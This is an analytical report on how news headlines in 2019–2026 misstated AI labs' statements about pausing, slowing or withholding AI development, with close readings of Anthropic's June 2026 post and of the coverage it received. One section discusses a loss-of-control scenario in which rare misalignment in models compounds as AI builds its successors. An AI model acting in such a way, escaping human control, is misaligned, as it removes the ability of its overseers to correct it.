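# How news headlines misstate AI labs' remarks about pausing, and how coverage shapes public understanding of AI risk

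## What a lab can mean by a pause, and how its words become news

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sometimes say that the world should be able to slow or stop this work. Headlines often present this as a call for a pause, meaning a temporary stop to training or developing the most capable systems. Some speakers did ask for a pause, but in other cases the company attached conditions or proposed something that would not affect its own training runs. A headline is a misstatement if it contains a claim that isn't in the source text, whatever the writer intended, and people who read only the headline can't tell.

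### Why a company in a race would talk about stopping

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it by capability, and so does *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, which sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. A frontier model from two years ago may therefore no longer be one. Lawmakers need a more definite standard, and California's SB 53 (reproduced in full in AGORA, 2025, an archive of AI legislation) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated, the law also requires a state department to consider every year whether the definition needs changing.

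Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors. People at a lab write code, run experiments, work out why a training run failed and decide what to try next. As models take over more of those tasks, each new model can shorten the work on the one after it. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean a future in which AI systems build their successors and humans mostly oversee and verify. The post separates this from a milder future in which AI does much of the labour while humans still choose the research directions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the term more broadly for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he says is already starting across the industry.

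In both uses, the worry is that if models improve faster than people can examine them, a fault in one generation may pass into the next before anyone finds it. That gives a lab a reason to want a pause, but it doesn't explain why the lab doesn't stop on its own.

The usual argument against pausing alone is competition. If one lab halts and its rivals carry on, the rivals take the lead, somebody still builds the dangerous systems, and the lab that worried most has the least say in how. A lab that reasons this way can prefer a joint halt to a race but still prefer the race to halting alone. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, that he thought a pause unlikely partly because companies do not trust one another to join it. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, is more pessimistic,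 arguing that every state and company would have a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium and that nobody could enforce one on a large government even if inspectors caught a violation.

The extra time also has to be useful. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the faults of stronger ones. He argues that today's models are good enough for this research, and that studying them for another year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Critics suspect commercial motives for such statements, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture (bending rules to a company's own advantage). Whatever its motive, a lab in this position has good reason to make any promise to stop conditional.

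### Five statements that go by one name

Reporters and commentators use "a call for a pause" for at least five different statements. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | Example | What happens to training the next morning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | "Every lab, ours included, should stop training larger models today." | It stops, if the labs comply. |
| Stop if others stop | "We will stop when our main rivals do, provided inspectors can confirm it." | Nothing changes until the rivals stop. |
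| Build the means to stop later | "Governments and labs should agree on inspections now, in case the world ever needs a pause." | It continues while others work on the inspections. |
| Go more slowly | "We will keep training new models but leave more time for safety tests between them." | It continues, at a lower rate of progress. |
| Delay one model | "We will start training our next model in May instead of March, because our security work is unfinished." | One lab moves one date. |

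A lab that says it would stop if others stopped is making a conditional commitment, which is different from calling for a pause now. It can publish that commitment and begin its largest training run the next day without breaking any promise. A sceptic may object, with some reason, that this commits the lab to little, since the lab may expect that the conditions will never be met. But readers can't raise that objection if the headline says the lab wants everyone to stop, because the headline omits the condition.

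Labs already make other conditional promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically write their safety frameworks as if-then commitments, with safety measures that take effect once a model reaches a set threshold. "Stop if others stop" depends on competitors' conduct rather than on what the lab's own model can do, so the lab has much less control over whether the condition is met.

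A lab can ask for the option to pause later without asking anyone to pause now. Creating that option means setting up the agreements and checks that would make a pause possible. This takes different work from pausing itself, because somebody has to decide what would trigger a pause, what would end it, and how one country could tell that another had really stopped its training runs.

"Go more slowly" describes a slowdown. Since September 2026 labs have used "pacing" to mean limiting the rate at which capabilities grow, and Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A delay to one model is narrower than any of these, since it affects one company for a limited time and lets its other research continue. Whether the company delays training or release also matters, because if only the release is delayed, the company may already be using the model internally.

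One text can contain several of these statements. In its June 2026 post, for instance, Anthropic supports having an option to pause and makes a conditional commitment to join a pause. Classifying a lab's position therefore requires reading its text sentence by sentence, and a ten-word headline is too short to convey the distinctions.

### The 2023 open letter

The word "pause" is prominent in the debate in large part because of an open letter that no lab wrote. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, and newspapers reported it a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, immediately and for at least six months. If the labs did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. The letter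 set no condition about who should stop first, although the institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign. Kahn (2023), reporting for Fortune, named two of them who ran AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, but they were signing a text written by an outside group.

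In its letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute added, "We agree. That point is now." OpenAI had given no date and had written about review and slower growth, but the institute used the remark to support an immediate stop. The institute printed the quotation in full, which a headline has no room to do, so readers could see where OpenAI's view ended and the institute's began.

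The institute also wrote that its request did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and repeated in its answers to questions that most research, and products already on the market, could continue. Coverage soon began to drop this qualification. Kahn's story has "6 month ban" in its web address, "moratorium" in its first sentence and "pause" in a photo caption. By September, the headline of Albergotti (2023), *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, had shortened the request to "pause AI", although in the interview itself Max Tegmark, the institute's president, protested: "We didn't call for a pause on everything." Even the institute, which had the most reason to keep the narrow wording, used the broad one on the letter's first anniversary, when it published Aguirre (2024), *The Pause Letter*, with a summary that refers to "our 'Pause AI' open letter".

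Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sent 143 emails to early signatories to learn what they meant by signing, and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none of the contributors had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. They wanted developers to be more careful, or regulators and the public to pay attention. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The sample is small and self-selected, and the work was a course paper, so it cannot show how common such views were among the tens of thousands who signed later. Tegmark likewise told Albergotti that he never expected an immediate pause and had wanted to make the conversation respectable.

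No pause followed, and Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. But the label kept spreading. Campaigners in Utrecht founded PauseAI in May 2023. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) refers to "the Pause letters" in the plural and appears to include the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no call for a pause. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so the looser label makes them signatories of a pause letter. The Internet Governance Project applied the label to Anthropic in June 2026, writing that the company had "resurfaced the call for a pause" and opening its commentary with the 2023 letter.

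### From the lab's post to the reader

A lab's statement usually begins as a long post on a website that few people visit for news. Reporters sometimes receive it before publication. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) drew on an advance copy of a 38-page essay by Amodei. A reporter may also question the company directly. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) includes an interview with Jack Clark, a co-author of the June post. The interview lets the company choose again what to emphasize and gives the reporter a quotation that isn't in the post. The reporter then files the story, and at many outlets an editor writes the headline.

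News agencies such as Reuters and the Associated Press supply text, called wire copy, to other outlets, many of which print it under their own headlines. This appears to have happened with coverage of the 2023 letter. On 29 March, GBH (2023), a public broadcaster in Boston, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) both carried the same run of paragraphs, including the subheading "What do they say?" Web addresses often preserve a version of the headline. GBH's refers to tech leaders urging a "pause", while the Inquirer's refers to a petition to "halt development".

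Other outlets rewrite the story from earlier reports. eWeek's *Anthropic Warning*, an article on a technology news site, relays part of the June 2026 post from Reuters's reporting and part from Axios's. It keeps the point that a useful slowdown would need several labs and clear rules for starting and ending it, so retelling does not always remove conditions. But if Reuters had left out a condition, a writer working only from its report could not have restored it.

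People then share the story. On social media, a link commonly appears as a headline and a picture, perhaps with a remark from whoever posted it. A reader may read only this, or click through to the article and from there to the lab's post. Not every story passes through every stage, and some readers go straight to the source.

Researchers who study the effects of news distinguish framing from agenda-setting, which is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important. Six months after the open letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with helping to make deep fears about AI normal to express, and reported that voters had begun telling pollsters they were concerned. Agenda-setting could explain this, but so could the technology itself, since GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter and people were trying chatbots for themselves. *Setting the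 AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Sweden, cites research finding that coverage of generative AI spikes around breakthroughs and policy debates. Those events can change people's minds on their own, so it is generally hard to separate their effect from that of the coverage.

Framing is how the presentation of an issue affects what people think about it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes earlier work that proposed four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI should advance as fast as possible. A reporter could present the same lab post as a warning about losing control of machines, or as a distraction from harms that AI already causes, without getting any facts wrong. Framing and misstatement are therefore separate problems. If a lab has asked for an option to pause because it fears losing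 control of AI, a reader may find the headline "Lab warns of runaway AI" slanted, but "Lab demands halt to AI" is false because the lab asked only for the option.

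## What Anthropic wrote in June 2026 and what the headlines said

The Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. It was written by Marina Favaro, who leads the institute, and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Most of the post is evidence that AI already speeds up Anthropic's own work. As of May, for example, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Slowing or pausing AI development comes up only at the end, in five paragraphs headed "What should we do?". The headlines about a pause are based on those paragraphs.

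### The closing paragraphs

The first sentence is hypothetical. Favaro and Clark write that "if it were possible to effectively slow the development of this technology", that would likely be a good thing, because it would give people more time to deal with the consequences. They approve of a slowdown, but "if it were possible" implies that nobody can yet bring one about, and "effectively" excludes a slowdown that some developers ignore.

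According to the second sentence, an ineffective slowdown could be worse than none, because everyone could end up in more danger if the careful labs slow down and the careless ones catch up. This is the usual argument from competition, applied to a whole group of labs. According to the third sentence, companies and governments will have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive and geopolitical pressure if there is no global coordination.

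Most news stories quoted the next sentence, in which Favaro and Clark write that it would be good if the world had "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI, so that social institutions and alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) can keep up. They support having the option but leave open whether and when anyone should use it.

The institute will do research and take unspecified actions to help build the systems needed for a credible slowdown or pause. Those systems would let developers check that others around the world had slowed or stopped, and that no bad actor was using the slowdown to get ahead in secret. Apart from a plan to hold talks and publish the results, this work is the only thing in the five paragraphs that Anthropic commits to whatever its rivals do.

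Anthropic discusses its own training runs in a single sentence. If verification systems existed, it writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Somebody therefore has to build those systems first, and the other developers have to slow down or stop in a way that the systems can confirm. Even then, Anthropic only "expects" that it would follow, which is weaker than a promise. Favaro and Clark also don't specify which developers count as near the frontier. If the list is long, a single refusal could be enough to release Anthropic.

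A conditional commitment like this can't start a pause by itself. Suppose two labs each declare that they will stop if the other verifiably stops. They keep their word if both stop, but also if both go on training. The declarations may reassure each lab that the other wouldn't exploit a joint stop, but someone still has to decide when everyone stops.

Favaro and Clark write that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped. The labs would also need rules on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The post doesn't propose any such rules.

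Favaro and Clark expect verification to be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. A lab can hide a training run far more easily than a state can hide a missile silo. The inputs to training have many other uses, so possessing them is little proof of a training run. Anyone who secretly continues while others pause could take the lead, which creates a strong incentive to cheat. Even detecting a violation, a lower standard than verifying that everyone has complied, would be much harder than with other technologies. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that verification is possible in principle, but they add that the infrastructure and trust behind such arrangements took decades to build, and they write, "We don't have that long."

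Favaro and Clark give one sentence to the option of a single lab stopping alone. A lab could do this immediately, but they think it would accomplish much less, because it would change who the front-runner is without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. They end with plans for talks among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies in the coming months. They don't give a start date or a length for a pause, or a size of training run above which labs should stop, and they don't ask any lab to stop, including their own. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter specified all three and asked labs to stop.

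### Nineteen headlines

The table below sorts nineteen headlines from the first days of coverage by what each one presents Anthropic as wanting. The scale has four steps:

1. An option or mechanism, such as a plan, that would make a pause possible.
2. A pause under a stated condition.
3. A pause, with no condition given.
4. A "freeze" or halt, again with no condition, which suggests a complete stop of unknown length.

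A headline that makes two claims goes by the stronger one, and identical headlines count once.

The Associated Press (AP) kept close to the post in Chan and O'Brien's (2026) *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, whose full headline ends with "if risks grow". The Philadelphia Inquirer repeated the headline word for word. The word "button" in The Business Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) likewise presents the pause as an option. Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026) use stronger verbs, but in both Anthropic wants a plan, which puts them on the first step. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* is the only conditional call,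 because it includes coordination and verification, the post's main requirements for a pause.

Other outlets left the conditions out of their headlines. On the evening of 4 June, the technology site SiliconANGLE published Wheatley's (2026) story, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*. CNA's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) and TheJournal.ie's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development* (2026) followed the next morning. So did Nolan's (2026) story in Fortune, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, whose headline continues "and urges a global pause on development". Reuters' own headline was *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* (2026), which the Australian site The Nightly shortened to *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control*.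 The American breakfast programme Good Morning America released two videos on the same day, *Anthropic urges pause in AI development, says industry needs 'brake pedal'* (2026) and *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development* (2026).

The Straits Times and PYMNTS both used "freeze" in their headlines, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) and *Anthropic Calls for Frontier AI Freeze to Prevent Self-Building Tech*. The word also appears in the second half of the headline on Isidore's (2026) CNN story, *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control*.

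Three headlines fit none of the steps. Axios's headline did not mention a pause. Engadget's *Anthropic proposes a global slowdown of AI development* (Moon, 2026) referred to a slowdown, not a pause. Gizmodo's *Anthropic sorta calls for pause on AI development* qualified the call with "sorta" but gave no condition or mechanism.

| What Anthropic wants, going by the headline | Outlet | Deciding words |
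|---|---|---|
| Option or mechanism | AP (Chan and O'Brien) | "urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause'" |
| Option or mechanism | The Business Times | "calls for AI pause button" |
| Option or mechanism | Arab News | "need coordinated plan to halt development if risks rise" |
| Option or mechanism | The Irish Times | "calls for plan to pause" |
| Conditional call | The Next Web | "urges a coordinated, verifiable pause" |
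| Plain call | SiliconANGLE (Wheatley) | "calls for global pause" |
| Plain call | CNA | "calls for pause of global AI development" |
| Plain call | TheJournal.ie | "calls for global 'pause'" |
| Plain call | Fortune (Nolan) | "urges a global pause on development" |
| Plain call | Reuters | "urges AI labs to pause development" |
| Plain call | The Nightly | "urges AI pause" |
| Plain call | Good Morning America, first video | "urges pause", "needs 'brake pedal'" |
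| Plain call | Good Morning America, second video | "calls for global pause" |
| Freeze or halt | The Straits Times | "calls for global freeze" |
| Freeze or halt | CNN (Isidore) | "calls for global freeze on development" |
| Freeze or halt | PYMNTS | "Calls for Frontier AI Freeze" |
| Outside the scale | Axios | no mention of a pause |
| Outside the scale | Engadget (Moon) | "proposes a global slowdown" |
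| Outside the scale | Gizmodo | "sorta calls for pause" |

Of the nineteen headlines, four describe an option or mechanism, one a conditional call, eight a plain call for a pause and three a call for a freeze. The other three fall outside the scale. Eleven therefore present Anthropic as asking for a pause or freeze with no condition attached. Another coder might classify a few differently. The title of the first Good Morning America video mentions a "brake pedal," which is a mechanism, and The Next Web's headline still presents Anthropic as urging a pause. Reclassifying either one would change the eleven to ten or twelve.

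The sample isn't random, because it includes only headlines that a web search can find, and a search for news about an AI pause favours headlines with the word "pause" in them. All the headlines are in English, and three of the outlets are in Singapore. The table shows that established news organisations printed each version, but not how common each version was or how many people saw it.

### The stories under the headlines

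Reuters seems to have changed its headline. The web address of its story has the words about a coordinated plan that Arab News printed, while the title is the plain call to pause. News sites usually make the address from an early headline, so the milder version probably came first. The text changed too. In the Arab News version, developers "should establish a coordinated, verifiable way" to slow down or pause. In the opening that Dawn (2026) printed under the stronger headline, Anthropic calls on the major labs "to consider a coordinated and verifiable pause". This is still weaker than "urges AI labs to pause", since a lab can consider a pause and decide against it.

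The more careful headlines also add a condition that Favaro and Clark didn't write. AP's ends with "if risks grow", Arab News's with "if risks rise", and The Irish Times's has the plan apply if society "struggles to manage the technology". The text that Arab News and The Irish Times carried says that labs would slow down if advanced systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage the risks. Anthropic's post has no such trigger. Favaro and Clark say that the purpose of a pause is to let society and research keep up, but they leave its trigger among the things yet to be specified. The reporters turned the purpose into a trigger, which is a reasonable gloss and does little harm, because readers will still think that the pause lies in the future and depends on events.

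More importantly, four articles leave out the sentence in which Anthropic says it expects it would join a verifiable pause. They are AP's story as The Philadelphia Inquirer printed it and the versions in Arab News, The Straits Times and Fortune. All four cover what a pause would require, and three quote the passage about the option, but a reader could finish any of them without learning what Anthropic had said about its own training runs.

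In Fortune, Nolan writes that Anthropic advocated a pause, "but only if" several well-resourced labs in several countries "agree to stop under the same conditions". In the post, those words describe what a meaningful pause would require, but Nolan presents them as the terms on which Anthropic supports one. A doctor who says that a vaccination campaign needs high uptake to stop an outbreak is not saying that she supports vaccination only if uptake is high. Nolan also quotes "agree" where Favaro and Clark wrote "agreeing", a small change that helps the phrase fit a sentence with a different meaning. Because the article never mentions the option, readers cannot tell from it that Anthropic was asking for something other than a pause.

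The misreading then supports a charge of inconsistency. Nolan points out that Anthropic, "despite advocating for a pause", had in February dropped a promise not to train a system unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said at the time that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone". Favaro and Clark gave the same reason in June for not stopping alone, so this is hardly a reversal. Critics can dispute that reason, or object that Anthropic has loosened its own rules while asking for global ones, but the contradiction Nolan implies depends on a call for a pause that the company hadn't made.

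The Straits Times ran an AFP story that adds to what Anthropic wrote. It reports Anthropic as saying that a real pause would need companies in several countries to stop "at the same time", and that the United States and China matter most among those countries. The closing paragraphs of the post name neither country and don't require everyone to stop at the same time. They refer to labs agreeing to stop "under the same conditions", which would also allow, for example, a rule that each lab stops when its models reach a certain level of capability. The China reference is a fair inference about who would have to take part, but AFP attributes it to Anthropic.

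The headlines that use "freeze" differ most from their stories, which are milder. The Straits Times story opens with Anthropic *suggesting* a *pause*, and its web address also uses "pause". CNN's Isidore opens with a warning that the industry "needs to build a 'brake pedal'", which is a mechanism rather than a freeze. Quartz (2026) did not have this mismatch. Its first sentence reports that Anthropic called for "a coordinated mechanism" that would let developers and governments slow or pause together.

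### Were the latest models escaping control?

A second claim appeared alongside the first. AFP's story, as published by TheJournal.ie and The Straits Times, opens by reporting that Anthropic suggested a pause "as the latest models are beginning to show signs" that people could lose control of them. The word "as" leaves unclear whether this is AFP's own observation or Anthropic's reason. A photo caption in The Straits Times attributes the claim directly to the company, beginning "Anthropic says the latest AI models are beginning to show signs", and the text with Good Morning America's first video also attributes it to Anthropic.

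Favaro and Clark did not write this about present models. The introduction to Anthropic's post says that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks" of people losing control of AI, but adds that "We are not there yet" and that it isn't inevitable. The other passage describes the last of three possible futures, in which the "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models" (cases where a model doesn't act as its developers intend) could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control. In the same future, the models might instead turn out to be well aligned and solve the problem themselves. Favaro and Clark think their evidence points towards the milder second future, in which people still choose the research directions.

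The post's evidence about current systems concerns their capabilities, and none of it involves a system trying to escape human control. In one experiment from April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. In another test, Claude suggested next steps for 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

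AFP's reporter may have been thinking of the "rare occurrences of misalignment", or of the remark that "the human role is narrowing", which closes the agency's story. Both describe the present and bear on control. But developers can still fully control a model that occasionally misbehaves, and a company that lets Claude write its code has chosen to hand over the work. Anthropic didn't report any signs of AI escaping control here, though such signs might exist in other research.

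Some headlines changed the claim less. TheJournal.ie's "could 'lose control'" kept the uncertainty but left out the self-improvement on which the danger depends. CNN wrote in its headline that AI "could soon escape human control", but the post used "sooner than most institutions are prepared for" to describe when recursive self-improvement could arrive, with loss of control as something that might follow. Futurism also merged the two events when it reported Anthropic as saying that AI is close to the stage at which it "can spiral out of human control". SiliconANGLE's headline used "before humans lose control", which treats the loss as certain unless somebody acts.

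### Whether "calls for a pause" was fair

The headlines that reported a plain call for a slowdown have considerable support. Favaro and Clark think an effective slowdown would likely be good. They want the means to bring one about, think time is short, and expect their company would take part. Few people would go to so much trouble to get those means if they had no wish to use them.

Ordinary usage also supports the defence of the headline. When a politician calls for a ceasefire, listeners assume she means that both sides should stop shooting. Readers might understand "calls for global pause" the same way, since "global" already suggests that every lab would stop together. On this view, the headline still conveyed the condition, because any sensible reader would supply it.

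Two groups that knew the subject and had opposite aims also read the post as a call for a pause. PauseAI, which campaigns for one, welcomed "a public plea for a pause" in *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that thinks a moratorium is unworkable, published *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026). Both quoted the sentence about the option, so neither was relying on a headline. Both had some use for the stronger reading, since it gave the campaigners an ally and the sceptics a position to criticise. Still, if people who had read the passage came away with this impression, headline writers who did the same were at least not inventing it.

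The ceasefire comparison is the best of these arguments, but it also shows where the defence fails. Someone who calls for a ceasefire wants both armies to stop now. Readers may well understand from "global" that every lab would have to stop, but they can't tell from it that nobody has been asked to stop yet. If every lab had done exactly what Favaro and Clark asked on 4 June, the labs would have sent people to meetings about verification on 5 June and kept training their models, whereas a pause would have required them to stop training. Clark made this distinction when he told CNN that Anthropic would "keep building" and might want the option of a brake "at some point in the future". A commenter quotes his answer under *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*.

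The headlines that said Anthropic had simply called for a pause were therefore wrong, though understandably so, since they conveyed which way Anthropic leaned but misreported what it asked for. ControlAI, which had no wish to flatter the company, read the text the same way in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, though it called the language deliberately vague. "Freeze" is a worse error because Favaro and Clark wrote "slow or temporarily pause", and a freeze leaves out both the slowing and the "temporarily". Engadget's "slowdown" is closer to their first sentence, but it still presents something they would welcome if it were possible as something they proposed. The Next Web's headline is the hardest to judge. It includes the two main conditions, and its only error is to say that Anthropic urged the pause itself, when the article describes a request that the industry "agree on a brake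 before it needs one".

Lack of space doesn't explain the difference. The Business Times conveyed the option to pause in eleven words, using the phrase "pause button", while SiliconANGLE used twelve to report a plain call. Scientific American's opening was equally short, saying that companies at the frontier "should be ready to slow down". Even the conditions fit into a sentence or two. Nine days after the post, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) summarized it as suggesting that the world might benefit from a slowdown, "Provided global peers agreed, and enforcement mechanisms could be set up".

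## Other lab statements about holding back, and how they were reported

Eleven headlines in June 2026 described Anthropic as asking for an unconditional pause or freeze. This may have been a one-off caused by a few ambiguous sentences in one post. To test that, this section makes the same comparison between text and headline for six of the other occasions when labs talked about holding back, from February 2019 to November 2026. A headline is too strong if it reports more restraint, or a bigger retreat from an earlier promise, than the lab's text contains, and too weak if it leaves the restraint out.

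### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had seven authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic.

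OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 and a technical paper, but held back the full model, its training data and the training code because it was concerned that people would use large language models to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build something similar, and hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish.

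The words "too dangerous" don't occur in the post, but they were in several headlines. WIRED's *The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public* presented the danger as a fact. The Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI, as did Gizmodo, whose headline had the company claiming that its text generator was "Too Dangerous to Release".

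The three headlines were too strong because they reported OpenAI's uncertainty about the model's safety as a finding that it was dangerous. They have a reasonable defence, since OpenAI withheld the model because it feared misuse, and in everyday speech people do call such a thing too dangerous to release. But a company can hold a product back while checking whether it is safe, without having found it unsafe. OpenAI later made this point itself. According to The Next Web, the company said on record that it hadn't meant journalists to think it was withholding a model it knew to be dangerous. It just wasn't completely sure that the model was safe, and it was worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

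KSL's headline "This AI is so good at writing that its creators won't let you use it" is lively but avoids the mistake. It describes what OpenAI did without saying how dangerous the model was.

Gizmodo made a second mistake in its opening paragraph, where it reported that the researchers had decided to "pump the brakes on the research". OpenAI had limited a release but hadn't announced any pause in research, and its post ended by inviting people excited about working on cutting-edge language models to apply for jobs. The post mentions slowing down AI only to explain that this kind of research is difficult to control, because the techniques are so basic to the field that nobody could restrict them without slowing AI as a whole.

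In May 2019 OpenAI released a middle-sized version and shared the larger ones with selected partners. It released the full model later that year, after other groups had published larger ones. That release would have made much more sense to a reader who knew about the experiment than to one who had read only "too dangerous to release" in February.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, made in 2023 and dropped in 2026

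In September 2023 Anthropic did promise to pause under certain conditions. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More capable models fell into higher levels, which required stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2023) wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it became able to build stronger models before it could follow the safety procedures for them.

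Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model for dangerous capabilities during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), and again every three months. If a test showed warning signs of the next level and the safeguards for that level weren't ready, the company would stop training and investigate. If the tests turned out to be overcautious, it could write new ones and continue. Otherwise training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put in place the safeguards for storing such a model. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

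This promise depended almost entirely on Anthropic's own models and safeguards rather than on its rivals. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic could then loosen its rules in consultation with governments.

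*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of the policy. From then on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments had become conditional in principle, although they note that others consider the original promise stronger than that.

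The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and, on the usual grounds of competition, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors didn't. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the older versions, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and adopts stricter ones if competitors do too, or if it has a clear lead.

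The new policy still contains promises to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building what it calls a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. These promises apply only to models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The June 2026 statement about joining a verified pause also made Anthropic's restraint depend on what other labs did.

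The February headlines were mostly right about this. The Wall Street Journal wrote that Anthropic "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", according to the blogger thezvi, who thought the wording oversimplified but not wrong (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Semafor's headline said Anthropic was easing its safety restrictions "to avoid slowing development". Duffy and Eadicicco's CNN story, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, used a harsher verb in its headline than in its opening, which said "loosening". But "core" was fair, because Anthropic itself had called the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

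Readers may have learned more about the pause from these headlines than from Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic (2026) explained the new policy at length without using the word "pause", while Semafor reported in its first sentence that Anthropic had "dropped its pledge to pause development". Anthropic said it changed the policy because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

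Some of the articles did exaggerate. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, is accurate, but Engadget wrote in the article that Anthropic was changing the policy "to lower safety guardrails". Williams and Freund found that the company hadn't lowered any existing safeguards. It had weakened its commitment to adopt stronger ones later. Semafor overstated the old promise, which made dropping it look like a bigger step. It wrote that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be certain that AI would be safe, but the 2023 policy had required particular safeguards, and no safeguard can provide certainty.

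CNN and Engadget also linked the change to the Pentagon, which was then in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models. CNN's headline placed the change "in the middle of" this dispute, and Engadget's placed it "in the wake of" a pressure campaign. Both were right about the timing, but readers will easily take "in the wake of" to mean "because of". Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the Pentagon, though a company that had given in to government pressure might not admit it. Neither the announcement nor the timing shows whether the pressure caused the change.

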